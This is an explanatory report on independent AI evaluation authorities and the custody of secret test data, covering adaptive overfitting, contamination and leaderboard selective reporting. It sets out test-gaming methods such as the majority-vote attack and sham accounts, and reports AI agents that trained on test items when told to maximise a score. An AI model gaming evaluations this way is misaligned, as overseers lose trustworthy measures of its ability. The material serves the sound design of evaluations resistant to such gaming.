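# Independent evaluation authorities for AI systems: design, funding and the care of withheld test data

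## What an evaluation authority is and why one was proposed

An evaluation authority is an independent body that tests AI products on data their developers never see, and publishes a score or a certificate. McGregor and Hostetler (2023) proposed these bodies under that name in *Data-Centric Governance*. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, had already argued that third-party auditors should check developers' claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness, but had left open who would pay the auditors. In 2026 several US states passed laws on a similar body, the independent verification organization. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe it as a licensed, expert-led body that assesses whether an AI system meets set criteria for safety,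 risk and trustworthiness. McGregor and Hostetler put more emphasis on the custody of test data than either of the other two papers.

The proposal's example is software that screens résumés. Two invented companies, G-Corp and N-Corp, each build an app that measurements show is far fairer to applicants than any human screener. Neither company can sell its app because nobody trusts the numbers, so each hires an outside auditor. Only G-Corp pays its auditor slightly more to keep running the same test for the whole market, and the human resources industry adopts that test as its standard. N-Corp's product is just as good, but it loses because buyers cannot compare its figures with anyone else's.

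The companies are invented, but real buyers also distrust vendors' claims. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports that Raghavan and colleagues examined hiring-software vendors' fairness claims and found limited evidence that did not allow comparison. *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, by Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), explains buyers' suspicion with the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". Buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones with the same marketing discount every seller's claims alike, so a firm that paid for careful work cannot charge for it. Buyers also have reasons to be wary. Amazon dropped a recruiting tool that had marked down women whose résumés contained the word "women's". Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Workday,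 which makes human resources software, had to face a lawsuit over claims that its screening tools unlawfully screened out applicants at other companies.

### How a fairness figure comes about

A developer first fits the software to training data, which here might be old résumés labeled by whether the applicant turned out to be suitable. The developer then runs the software on test data, résumés not used in the fitting, and counts the errors to see whether it has learned anything general. Fairness also needs a measurable definition. In one of McGregor and Hostetler's examples, it means that error rates do not differ statistically between demographic groups. Confirming only that the software never receives sensitive facts, such as an applicant's race, would be a weaker check, because the software might still receive the applicant's location, which can correlate with race. A test's construct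 validity is the degree to which it measures the property it is meant to measure.

A benchmark is a test that a whole field shares to compare and improve its systems. Benchmarks are usually public, which is a serious weakness when the software being tested learns from data. If test items or close copies get into the training data, the software can reproduce the answers without having the skill, a problem researchers call contamination. Developers can also spoil a test without seeing its items, by repeatedly submitting new versions and keeping whatever raises the score. This is called adaptive overfitting.

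Goodhart's law underlies both. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its best-known form in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A score on a thousand test résumés helps predict how software will handle next year's applicants only because those résumés are an ordinary sample of what it will process. Once engineers work on the score itself, they can raise it without improving how the software handles next year's applicants. McGregor and Hostetler quote the remedy from Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, which is to lock the test set away until all work on the system is over and, if the result disappoints, collect a new test set before trying again. Following this advice literally would be expensive for anyone who wants to test a whole market year after year.

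### Audits, certificates and accreditation

Other industries have established terms for outside checking. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes its definitions from an international standard, ISO/IEC 17000. Testing only determines a characteristic of a product by a specified method. An audit is a systematic, documented examination of records and other information to determine how far someone meets a set of requirements. Certification is a statement by an outside body that a product meets a stated requirement. When the manufacturer makes that statement about its own product, it is only a supplier's declaration, which is roughly what G-Corp and N-Corp had to offer at the start. Accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial enough for its work. An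 accreditor would assess the people who test and certify résumé software, not the software itself. Similarly, the US workplace safety agency recognises private laboratories to check products used at work, and then audits the laboratories.

Writers on AI use "audit" more loosely. For Brundage and colleagues, it means assessing an organisation's past or present behaviour against principles, regulations or norms. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) defines evaluation as measuring a system's performance or impact, and treats it as one possible part of a safety audit that may also cover documents and the company's governance. New York City has had rules for bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they largely leave the auditor to decide how to get access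 to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, so two vendors that have both passed "an audit" may have been examined in quite different ways.

A pass also applies only to what was tested. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reported on a Stanford study of hiring tools that can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role. Carnahan and Phelps make the same point with the example of a coffee pot, where a standard for the electrical safety of the cord does not help if the danger is in the heating element.

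### Why an outside body should hold the data

McGregor and Hostetler begin with the company making an AI product and divide its work among four teams, which set the requirements, collect the data, build the system and verify it before release. They argue that if any two of these teams merge, the interests of one will take over. People who set product goals are close to the revenue and want few limits on shipping, so they should not also decide when a product may ship. Builders who verify their own work tend to change the requirements to match what the system can already do. If the builders also hold the test data, nobody can tell whether they have used it, so a high score may be misleading. These claims are practitioners' judgement, offered without measurements, though few are surprising.

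Even when a company's builders and evaluators work in separate teams, they answer to the same management. In another of the paper's stories, N-Corp's builders have data from one country, but the company plans to sell in thirty. Its verification team tries to block the launch everywhere else, but the company overrules the team because it fears that its rival will get there first. McGregor and Hostetler worry that firms rushing to capture a market will press their own evaluators to certify products too early.

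Many industries have this conflict of interest. According to the proposal, it is especially acute in AI because the test data cannot be made public. A carmaker would find it very hard to cheat a properly constructed crash test, even one that everybody understands, but an AI developer who gets hold of the test data can simply train on it. The developer is therefore the last party who should keep the data. An outsider has to hold it, and buyers have to trust that outsider because they will never see the questions either. The proposal calls for independent entities that run data-driven evaluations as a service and accept responsibility for looking after the data.

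Besides keeping the test data secure, the keeper has to report scores without revealing much about the test items, and has to renew the collection as the world changes. For example, a test for software that tracks vehicles needs the new car models. The keeper also has to run the developer's product without revealing the test to the developer, who has its own reasons to protect the product. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call this the problem of mutual privacy in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*.

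Developers need something to practise on. McGregor and Hostetler suggest that the developer's side build a stand-in for the secret test, using the same written requirements but different data, often simulated. They see the mismatch between the two as an advantage, and give the example of a filter for abusive comments that rated a sentence containing "idiot" 84% toxic, but the same sentence with "idiiot" only 20%. Engineers who know only that users will try to get round the filter have to deal with misspelling in general, rather than just work through the examiner's list of misspellings.

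The proposal cites machine-learning competitions, where organisers score entries on data that the entrants do not have, as a forerunner of evaluation authorities. Its two main examples support the idea less directly than it suggests. In 2015 a team in ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs, used sham accounts to query the private test set and tuned its model to the scores. The organisers banned the team, but the case also shows a risk for any evaluation authority, because the team needed only the scores to spoil the test. In the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which Facebook launched in 2019 to find software that spots manipulated videos, one entry came first with about 83% accuracy on videos that Facebook had made itself. On videos from real users, it dropped to about 57% and 905th place. This is a strong argument for testing on data from the setting where people will use the product,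 but weaker evidence for secrecy, because the two sets of videos came from different sources.

### What developers and buyers would gain

The first benefit McGregor and Hostetler claim for developers is that independent evaluation keeps them from fooling themselves. *Is your AI a "Clever Hans"?*, by McGregor, Brennen and Hostetler, illustrates this with the horse that became famous in 1904 for doing sums by stamping its hoof. The horse was responding to its owner's body language without the owner realizing it. A developer who writes both the software and its test can easily be fooled in the same way. McGregor and Hostetler write that passing an evaluation could "perhaps" also serve as evidence of due diligence if someone sues. Buyers would get ratings they can compare, like crash ratings for cars or energy labels for appliances.

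Another argument for an evaluation authority is cost. An audit of one language model, RoBERTa, took eight people several months. McGregor and colleagues estimate that once a test exists as code and data, running it on the next product can cost effectively nothing. That estimate leaves out the upkeep of the data, which, by McGregor and Hostetler's reasoning, continues for as long as anyone relies on the test.

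They have in mind Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which has tested electrical safety since 1894 and whose "UL Listed" mark appears on most power adapters. By 2024 both men worked at UL's Digital Safety Research Institute. They write that people will not buy electrical systems without electrical standards, and that AI systems often go unsold because buyers have no reliable way to judge them. This now looks wrong as a general claim about the market. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 91 percent of North American respondents reported that their organisations used AI in at least one business function, and those organisations adopted it without any such authority. Missing ratings may still affect which vendor wins and at what price, and the résumé story depends only on that. The comparison with UL is also imperfect because an evaluation authority has to hide its test items, even if it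 publishes its requirements, whereas ordinary standards are public documents that a manufacturer can design to.

### The narrower definition of 2024

*AI Evaluation Authorities* (Chadda, McGregor and colleagues, 2024), a paper that came with a software prototype, defines the term more narrowly. An authority is one or more tests, secured and run as a program, which a trusted organisation maintains to set and revise safety standards or scores. The definition no longer includes the word "independent". Developers may write tests themselves, although Chadda and colleagues warn that they are the people most biased about what their system can do.

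Chadda and colleagues contrast an evaluation authority with a benchmark. Developers improve their systems by optimizing for a benchmark, which engineers call "hill-climbing", according to Weidinger and colleagues. An authority judges systems, and it keeps its tests secure so that no one can optimize for them. The same test set, such as a thousand résumés, could serve either purpose, depending on who may see what. Chadda and colleagues would therefore release only high-level findings. They also hope that published comparisons will make companies compete to build the safest model, much as ImageNet spurred progress in image recognition. But a company that competes on a ranking is optimizing for it, whether or not it can see the test items.

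The 2024 design also stops short of certification, which needs a stated requirement that a product either meets or fails. Chadda and colleagues want the authority to act as a gate before release, but they find it difficult to defend any threshold of "good enough", and their sample report compares systems without recommending one. Kalkar and colleagues would limit any finding to a particular version of a system in a particular use. They note that the same model may draft emails and screen job applicants, and that perhaps only the screening warrants outside evaluation. That limit is hard to reconcile with a single rating for a whole product category, which made G-Corp's audit worth paying for.

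The proposal contains several claims that could prove true or false separately:

- A test that developers never see stays informative for longer than a public one, even after many products have taken it many times.
- An evaluator can run a company's product on secret items while both sides keep their secrets.
- The resulting score measures what buyers, and the people whom the product affects, care about.
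- Published ratings change what buyers choose and what developers build.
- An evaluator can stay honest when the company under test pays the bill, as G-Corp does.
- A pass carries weight in court as evidence of due diligence.
- Somebody can tell a competent and independent evaluator from one that merely calls itself so.

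## How a secret test loses its value with use: the theory

Every score the evaluation authority releases reveals a little about the answers, even when the test items stay secret. Statisticians have worked out how fast a test can lose its value through the resulting adaptive overfitting, and how to slow that loss.

### One honest evaluation

Suppose the authority holds 10,000 résumés, each with a correct yes-or-no answer about whether the applicant was suitable, and runs one vendor's software on them once. If the résumés are a random sample of those the software will meet in use, the score estimates its true accuracy. The standard error, or typical size of the chance error in that estimate, is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the true accuracy and n the number of items. For 10,000 items it is at most half a percentage point, which occurs when p is one half, so about 95 times in 100 the score will be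 within one point of the true accuracy. Fairness figures are less exact because they compare groups. If only 1,000 of the résumés come from one demographic group, the margin for that group can reach three points.

With more products there are more chances of a lucky score. The usual allowance for this is the union bound: the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on ranking the entries in machine-learning competitions, apply it to k products and n items:

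chance that any score is off by more than ε ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

For 10,000 items and a 5% chance of error, ε is 1.4 points for one product, 2.3 points for 1,000 products and 3 points for a million. (The first figure is 1.4 points rather than one because the formula is a little more cautious than the standard error.) The number of products affects ε only through its logarithm, so one set of 10,000 résumés could serve a whole market for decades if no product depended on the test items. The formula requires that condition, which no longer holds once a developer sees a score and changes the product in response.

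### The majority-vote attack

Blum and Hardt devised an attack that shows how much difference this makes. A slightly stronger version works as follows for a developer who knows nothing at all about résumés:

1. Fill in 1,000 answer sheets by tossing a coin for each of the 10,000 answers, submit them all and note the scores.
2. Wherever a sheet scores below 50%, reverse all its answers, so that 49.6% becomes 50.4%.
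3. For each résumé, give the answer that most of the 1,000 sheets now give.

The resulting sheet scores about 60%. Each random sheet's score differs from 50% by chance, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The average difference is about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4 points, so after the reversals the average sheet is right 50.4% of the time. On any one résumé, an average of about 504 of the 1,000 votes are therefore correct. The standard deviation of that count is about 16 votes, which puts the average a quarter of a standard deviation above a tie. Under a normal approximation, the majority is then right about 60% of the time. When k is well below n, the gain over 50% is roughly √(k/n) divided by π.

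The same method would be right half the time on new résumés, so the ten-point gain is entirely false. It is more than four times the 2.3 points that the union bound allows for 1,000 sheets written in advance. Picking the highest-scoring random sheet would have given about 51.6%.

The union bound fails here because the last sheet depends on the first 1,000 scores. Each of the 1,000 sheets may or may not need reversing, so the developer could end up with any of 2^1,000 final sheets. A bound covering all of them is 18.7 points wide. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) turned this way of counting into a general method. If everything a developer has learned from the test fits into k bits, there are at most 2^k possible histories, and the bound needs to cover only the products those histories lead to. An authority can therefore protect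 its test by limiting the number of possible histories.

The original attack discards the sheets that score below half, and would reach about 57% on these numbers. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, give more weight to sheets with more informative scores, which would raise the figure to about 62%. They also cite an old result in combinatorics that someone who can choose the answer to each item separately can recover the whole answer key to a test of n items from on the order of n/log n scores, fewer than one per item.

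Contestants in a competition usually have the questions and lack only the answers. A developer who deals with an evaluation authority has neither, but can still use the majority vote. The developer submits software that turns the text of each résumé into a coin toss by a fixed rule, so the same résumé always gets the same answer. The final product repeats all 1,000 tosses for each résumé and takes the majority vote.

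The method also works when a vendor starts from good software instead of coin tosses, as any serious vendor would. Suppose a vendor has two versions, both 80% accurate, that disagree on 2,000 of the 10,000 résumés, so that exactly one is right about each of those. If the vendor submits 1,000 random mixtures of the two and takes the same kind of vote, its apparent accuracy on the disputed résumés rises from 50% to about 71%, and its overall score from 80% to about 84%. Even 100 mixtures would add 1.4 points. An engineer who tries a hundred small changes and keeps every one that raised the score is running a crude version of this attack, perhaps in good faith.

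A secret test stays useful for longer when its items have many possible answers. Feldman and colleagues prove that, for a developer with no prior knowledge, the number of submissions needed for a given false gain grows at least in proportion to the number of answer options. When they attacked ImageNet, whose test set has 50,000 photographs and 1,000 possible labels, their best method gained only about 3% from 5,000 submissions. A developer with a good model can remove part of this protection by narrowing each photograph down to two likely labels, and a test whose only answers are "suitable" and "unsuitable" lacks it from the start.

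This theory describes the worst case. Ordinary developers seem to do much less damage. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little sign of substantial overfitting in over one hundred competitions. But an authority whose ratings have financial consequences cannot assume that every developer will behave like those in the competitions.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish fewer scores. Under the Ladder, the authority first chooses a step, say two points, and keeps a record of the developer's best published score. It scores each new version privately. If the score beats the record by more than the step, the authority publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise, it repeats the old record, whether the new version was slightly better or far worse.

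The coin-tossing developer gains almost nothing under this rule. After a first published score of 50%, a random sheet would change the reply only if it scored above 52%, four standard deviations above the expected score. The chance that at least one of 1,000 sheets scores that high is about 3%.

The proof counts the possible histories of the best score. That score can rise by a full step only a limited number of times before it reaches 100%, so a complete history consists of a few dates and a few values. Blum and Hardt show that the error in the best score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^⅓, whatever the developer does. With 10,000 items, 1,000 submissions and a five-point step, their theorem guarantees a margin of about 16 points, which is useless for a rating. But the margin grows slowly with use, and a million submissions widen it only to about 19 points. *Climbing a shaky ladder*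 (2017) improves the rate to about n^−0.4 by adding noise.

In trials, the Ladder did much better than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt simulated a test of 4,000 items and used an attack adapted to the Ladder, but the published score stayed within the range expected by chance. When they used the method of the competition platform Kaggle, which rounds scores to five decimal places, the score soon drifted from the true value. They also reran a real Kaggle contest on photograph quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder swapped a few places in the top ten, but none of the swaps was statistically significant.

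The developer no longer hears about small gains or failures, and it is uncertain how much that hurts. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop models for eight tasks and told some of them only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best. On fresh data, those agents did as well as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better. But they had training data from the same source as the test. A résumé vendor that practises on a substitute test built from different data has less to go on, so losing the full scores may hurt it more.

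A Ladder for each developer also assumes that the authority knows who the developers are. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, so a developer with ten shell companies would require about ten times as many résumés. The ImageNet team with the sham accounts had exploited the same weakness. Blum and Hardt suggest instead running one Ladder for each place in the ranking, which works no matter how many accounts anyone has.

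### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, for reusing withheld test data, also called a holdout. It is meant for people who want to know whether findings from their own data hold more widely. The keeper of the secret data compares a product's accuracy on the developer's data with its accuracy on the secret data, adding random noise to the comparison. If the two are close, the keeper confirms this and says nothing more. If they are far apart, the developer has overfitted, and the keeper releases an estimate of the true accuracy, also with random noise added.

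The use of noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about people without exposing any one of them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that an algorithm is differentially private if changing any single record barely changes the probability of any possible output. In a differentially private test, no reply depends much on any one résumé, so the noise hides the small hints about individual résumés that the majority vote combines.

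Thresholdout can answer exponentially many questions in the number of test items, n, as long as the developer's overfitting triggers no more than about n² of the noisy replies. Noise helps even if the authority just adds it to every score. For k submissions, Feldman and colleagues give the worst-case error as roughly k^¼/√n, compared with √(k/n) for exact scores. Doubling the error therefore takes sixteen times as many submissions with noise, rather than four times as many. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical algorithm can stay accurate for much more than n² arbitrary questions when each is chosen in light of earlier answers. For 10,000 items that is 100 million questions, so an authority need not worry about the limit.

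Thresholdout has two drawbacks for an evaluation authority. First, it limits what developers learn about the secret data only when their own data resemble it. McGregor and Hostetler want the developer's stand-in to differ from the real test, so the two accuracies will often be far apart for reasons unrelated to overfitting. Every such gap triggers a noisy reply and uses up part of the allowance. Second, the noise prevents the developer from telling whether a half-point gain is real, and it may reverse the ranking of two nearly equal products.

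### How many submissions to allow

McGregor and Hostetler ask the steward of the data to control the release of scores, but don't say how many can safely be released. The table gives limits calculated from the counting argument, for a test of 10,000 items at 95% confidence. These limits hold whether or not the developer is honest.

| What the developer learns | Submissions | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
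| The result of a single evaluation | 1 | 1.4 points |
| "Fail" each time until the first pass, then no more attempts | 1,000 | 2.3 points |
| Pass or fail, with more attempts after a pass | 20 | 3.0 points |
| Whether each version beats the previous best, with at most seven improvements | 50 | 3.3 points |
| Exact scores | 1,000 | at least 12 points under the weighted attack |

The second row can allow 1,000 attempts because a developer who hears "fail" every time learns nothing that would change the next version. The developer could have written the whole series in advance, so the ordinary union bound applies. Dwork and colleagues build on the same idea in a second algorithm, SparseValidate. If a product has to be 90% accurate, a pass mark of 92.3% would keep out every substandard version among the first 1,000, with 95% confidence. This works very well for a certificate, but it is the harshest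 rule for developers, since a vendor whose product treats one group unfairly would not find out which group, or by how much. Someone also has to defend the pass mark, which Chadda and colleagues found hard to do.

The fourth row uses the formula of Bertran and colleagues. With the 5,000 items they used, the margin was 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh.

A developer that keeps improving a certified product needs a rule for updates. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, propose one called REUSE. It returns only "accept" or "reject" and divides a single allowance for error among all possible histories of accept and reject decisions, so it requires more evidence as the number of possible histories grows. By their formula, if two versions give different answers on a fifth of 10,000 items, the first update needs a real gain of about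 1.4 points to be accepted reliably. The fiftieth update, after five acceptances, needs about 3.4 points.

Sun and colleagues tried the REUSE rule on a program that repeatedly modified a classifier of forest types, using 2,000 test items. When the program accepted whatever scored best, it accepted 13 changes per run, nearly a fifth of which brought no real gain. With REUSE, it accepted about three per run, all of them real gains, and the final classifier was just as accurate. A simpler correction that makes no allowance for adaptive choices also accepted no false gains, so the trial is weak evidence that this allowance was needed. However, the simpler correction rejected many real gains at that test size.

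### Rounding and category scores

Rounding scores is the easiest precaution but a poor one by itself. Blum and Hardt prove that their attack works on any scores accurate to within 1/√n, which is one percentage point for a test of 10,000 items. Rounding to whole points may even help the coin-tossing developer. About 680 of the 1,000 sheets would come back as 50%, and the developer could discard them. Luck moved the other 320 furthest from 50%, and their votes alone would score about 61%. Rounding to the nearest five points would defeat the coin tosses. But if a product's exact score were close to 82.5%, small changes would flip its rounded score between 80% and 85%, and the developer could learn from the flips what the decimals used to show. The Ladder also rounds scores, but most of its protection comes from its rule about when to publish them.

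Developers most want scores by category, such as accuracy for each type of job or error rates for each demographic group. Publishing many of these scores is dangerous because the Ladder relies on new records being rare. If buyers can weight the categories as they please, many more versions will be the best by somebody's weighting, and the authority will have a reason to publish a score for each. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that the number of test items needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of categories, until it reaches the order of √k for k submissions. With a single overall score, it grows only with the logarithm of k.

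They also attacked four public benchmarks for language models, each with five to ten categories, by submitting thousands of random mixtures of two models. When the attacker saw an overall score only if it set a new record, the final mixture came first on the used items but not on fresh ones in an average of 49% of trials. The figure rose to 95% when the attacker saw the category scores of every mixture that no earlier mixture had matched or beaten in every category. The final mixture never came first on fresh items.

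According to Allouah and Duchi's analysis, the test's loss of value grows far more slowly if users may compare products on one category at a time but may not combine categories freely. An authority could therefore run a separate Ladder for each demographic group and publish only the record scores. The vendor would learn that its product had improved on its worst group, but would not get a full profile of each version. Buyers could no longer rank products for their own mix of jobs.

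### Rotating, retiring and replacing items

Spreading submissions over several pools of items does not by itself prevent inflated scores. If the 10,000 résumés are split into five pools of 2,000 and each pool receives 200 of the coin-toss sheets, the ratio of submissions to items is unchanged, so the vote still reaches about 60% on every pool. Judging the final version on a pool that has never given the developer any feedback does help, because the coin-toss product falls back to 50% there. Kaggle uses this method. In the photograph contest, 3,600 items supplied the running scores and another 8,400 decided the winner.

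This is the only precaution that lets developers have more detail. The authority can report scores from a feedback pool freely because no certificate depends on it. It might use a pool to decide certificates for the first few years, then use it for feedback, and finally give it to developers as practice material. But a single evaluation on 2,000 résumés has a margin of error of about two points instead of one, so an authority that wants both precision and fresh pools has to collect several times as much data.

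When to retire a pool depends much more on how much information the authority has released from it than on its age. After 200 "fail" results a pool may be almost as good as new, but after 200 exact scores it is suspect. The authority can decide how much to release before the pool opens, and close the pool once it reaches that limit. *New algorithm aimed at combating science's reproducibility problem* (2015) notes that the reusable holdout could warn its users when they were exhausting a dataset. A test can also become too easy. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which current methods reach about 99.87%, leaving almost no room to tell a better product from a worse one.

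Replacing the test pool makes ratings from different years harder to compare, because the new pool may be easier. Running a few older products on both pools measures the difference. The older products also help detect drift, which is change in the world that the test represents. All the guarantees above assume that the test items resemble what the product will encounter in use, and they provide no way to tell when this stops being true. McGregor and Hostetler expect the steward to monitor drift continuously, using diagnostic information from products already in use.

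For résumés, the authority could collect 1,000 new ones each year and run both the current products and an old version that its developer finished before the pool opened, and which therefore cannot have overfitted to it. If the old version's accuracy drops on the new résumés, the applicants or the jobs have changed. If only a current product's accuracy drops, overfitting is the likelier explanation. With a sample this size, a drop has to exceed about three percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The authority can keep the results to itself, so this check takes nothing from the developer, although the developer or its customers have to supply the diagnostic information.

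### What the theory leaves out

Every bound so far assumes that information gets out only through scores. If a vendor's software runs on the vendor's own servers, the authority has to send it the résumés, and after one evaluation the vendor can have a copy of all 10,000. Limits on submissions then do not protect the items, unless the authority can hide them during the test, for instance with special hardware. Bertran and colleagues also gave some of their agents direct access to the test items and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score was then more than 10% better than performance on fresh data. Some of the agents had trained on the items. If the items came from public sources, the language model inside a product may also have been trained on them before the authority collected them.

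The theory also doesn't address whether the test measures the right thing. Its guarantees concern the gap between a product's score on the test items and its score on all items of the same kind, marked in the same way. If the marking is wrong, more data and fewer submissions will make the score more precise but won't correct it. One standard criticism of benchmarks, listed in Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), is that models exploit quirks of the data. The résumé test has such a quirk. An employer finds out whether an applicant was suitable only after hiring that person, so the answer key covers only the people whom earlier recruiters chose. Software could score very well on the test while rejecting the same good applicants those recruiters rejected.

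## Measured effects of leaked and over-used tests

Contamination inflates scores far more than repeated scoring does. In experiments, models that had memorised a test scored close to 100% without any of the skill it was meant to measure. In ordinary competitions where developers saw only their scores, repeated scoring usually inflated accuracy by less than one percentage point, though a fraction of a point can decide a ranking. A test that has been neither leaked nor over-used can still give badly misleading results.

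### Models that have seen the answers

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text to which they had deliberately added up to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark with 5,000 test problems from mathematics competitions. The models had five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The researchers trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies, which made the effect of adding more copies easy to see.

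With ten copies or fewer of the test in their training text, the models did about as badly as models that had never seen it. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. The test set is about 1.4 million tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads), so 100 copies made up only about 2% of the largest model's roughly 6.9 billion training tokens, and about 20% of the smallest model's. Larger models gained more from any given number of copies, even though the copies were a smaller share of their training text.

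The models learned no mathematics from the copies of the test in their training data. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems while keeping the numbers, and separately changed the numbers while keeping the wording. Accuracy fell to roughly zero in both cases, however many copies the models had trained on. Models trained on 316 copies solved at most about one reworded problem in 5,000. An evaluation authority could use the same check by rewriting a sample of its résumés without changing the facts. If a product does much worse on the rewritten versions, it has probably been exposed to the originals.

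A single copy was too little to raise the scores, but it did leave a trace. The researchers also measured each model's loss, which is lower the more probable the model finds the correct solutions. They fitted the usual formula for how loss falls with the computing power C spent on training:

loss = E + C₀ · C^(−α)

Here C₀ and α are constants, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. For models that had never seen the test, E was 3.594. Almost all the contaminated models had a lower loss than that, even with only one copy of the test in their training data. If the formula holds at any scale, one leaked copy lowered the loss more than unlimited training on clean text could have. An authority with access to a model's probabilities might therefore detect a leak before it affects the score.

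Later training can hide a leak or undo its effects. Longer training on fresh text diluted the effect of test copies in the training data. Further training on MATH's official practice problems helped models that had been trained on few copies of the test, but models trained on more than ten copies then assigned lower probability to the test solutions, because they were forgetting what they had memorised. A product's score may therefore drop after an update only because the model has lost memorised test answers.

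Memorised answers were also sensitive to temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness a language model uses when choosing each token. When the researchers raised it from 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, to 1, heavily contaminated models scored up to 40 times lower, while lightly contaminated ones lost about half their score. Long solutions suffered most, since one wrong token can throw off the rest of a memorised answer. A résumé screener that answers only "suitable" or "unsuitable" has almost nothing to recite, so raising the temperature would do little to reveal whether it had memorised the test.

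These models are tiny by current standards and could solve almost none of the problems without memorization, so the experiment can't show how memorization and real skill combine in a model that has both. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that the thresholds may shift at larger scale. It would be unwise to assume that ten copies are safe, since larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

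### Traces of benchmarks in released models

Outsiders can seldom inspect a commercial model's training data, so they have to look for indirect signs of leakage. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this for 31 models in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, using two sets of mathematical problems, MATH and GSM8K. Each set has training problems and separate test problems.

Xu and colleagues' method relies on models predicting familiar text more easily. They had ChatGPT write three paraphrases of each item, then measured how much better each model predicted the original wording than the paraphrases. For one measure, they cut each item off at five random points and checked whether the model continued it with exactly the right five tokens. If a model's advantage on the original wording was much larger for practice items than for test items, it had probably trained on the practice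 items.

About half of the 31 models showed signs of having trained on practice items, which is a much weaker finding than if half had seen the test. Practice items are meant for training, and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 disclosed that GPT-4's training included them. The complaint is that many developers don't disclose this, which makes comparisons unfair. There is less evidence that models trained on test items. The clearest case is Qwen-1.8B, a small model that correctly completed all five samples for 223 GSM8K practice items, 67 MATH practice items and 25 MATH test items. Those 25 were less than 1% of the MATH test items that the researchers sampled.

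The method can also miss a leak. If a model has seen the practice and test items equally often, comparing them shows no difference. Aquila2-34B had accidentally trained on the whole GSM8K test set, but it reproduced the items poorly because it wrote "The answer is" where the original had a row of hash signs. A check that finds no leak therefore can't prove that a model never saw the test items. Keeping the items secret from the start is much easier than showing afterwards that nobody used them.

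### Publishing only the best result

Secrecy doesn't help if a developer can have many versions tested and publish only the best score. The best-documented dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method, turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. On the usual chess scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes. Visitors keep asking new questions, so developers can't simply memorise the test.

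In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies had privately tested many unreleased versions and could choose which result to publish. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models, plus 16 on the site's separate ranking for vision models, and Google tested ten. They found no private versions from academic laboratories.

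Singh and colleagues tested the effect of a second attempt by entering one of their own models twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The margins of error were around 20 points either way, so chance easily explains the gap between the identical copies. But a provider that is allowed to withdraw results can still benefit from chance by keeping only its highest score.

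The size of the advantage from testing many versions is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it but reported the result inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena, which operates the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes come in.

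A rough calculation comes out much closer to the operator's figure. With 3,000 votes each against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a rating is about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would look about 14 points better than it is. With 1,000 votes each, the false gain would be about 25 points. If the versions differ in quality, choosing the best one also brings a real gain, and LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which enters models in the Arena, and LMArena was defending its own ranking.

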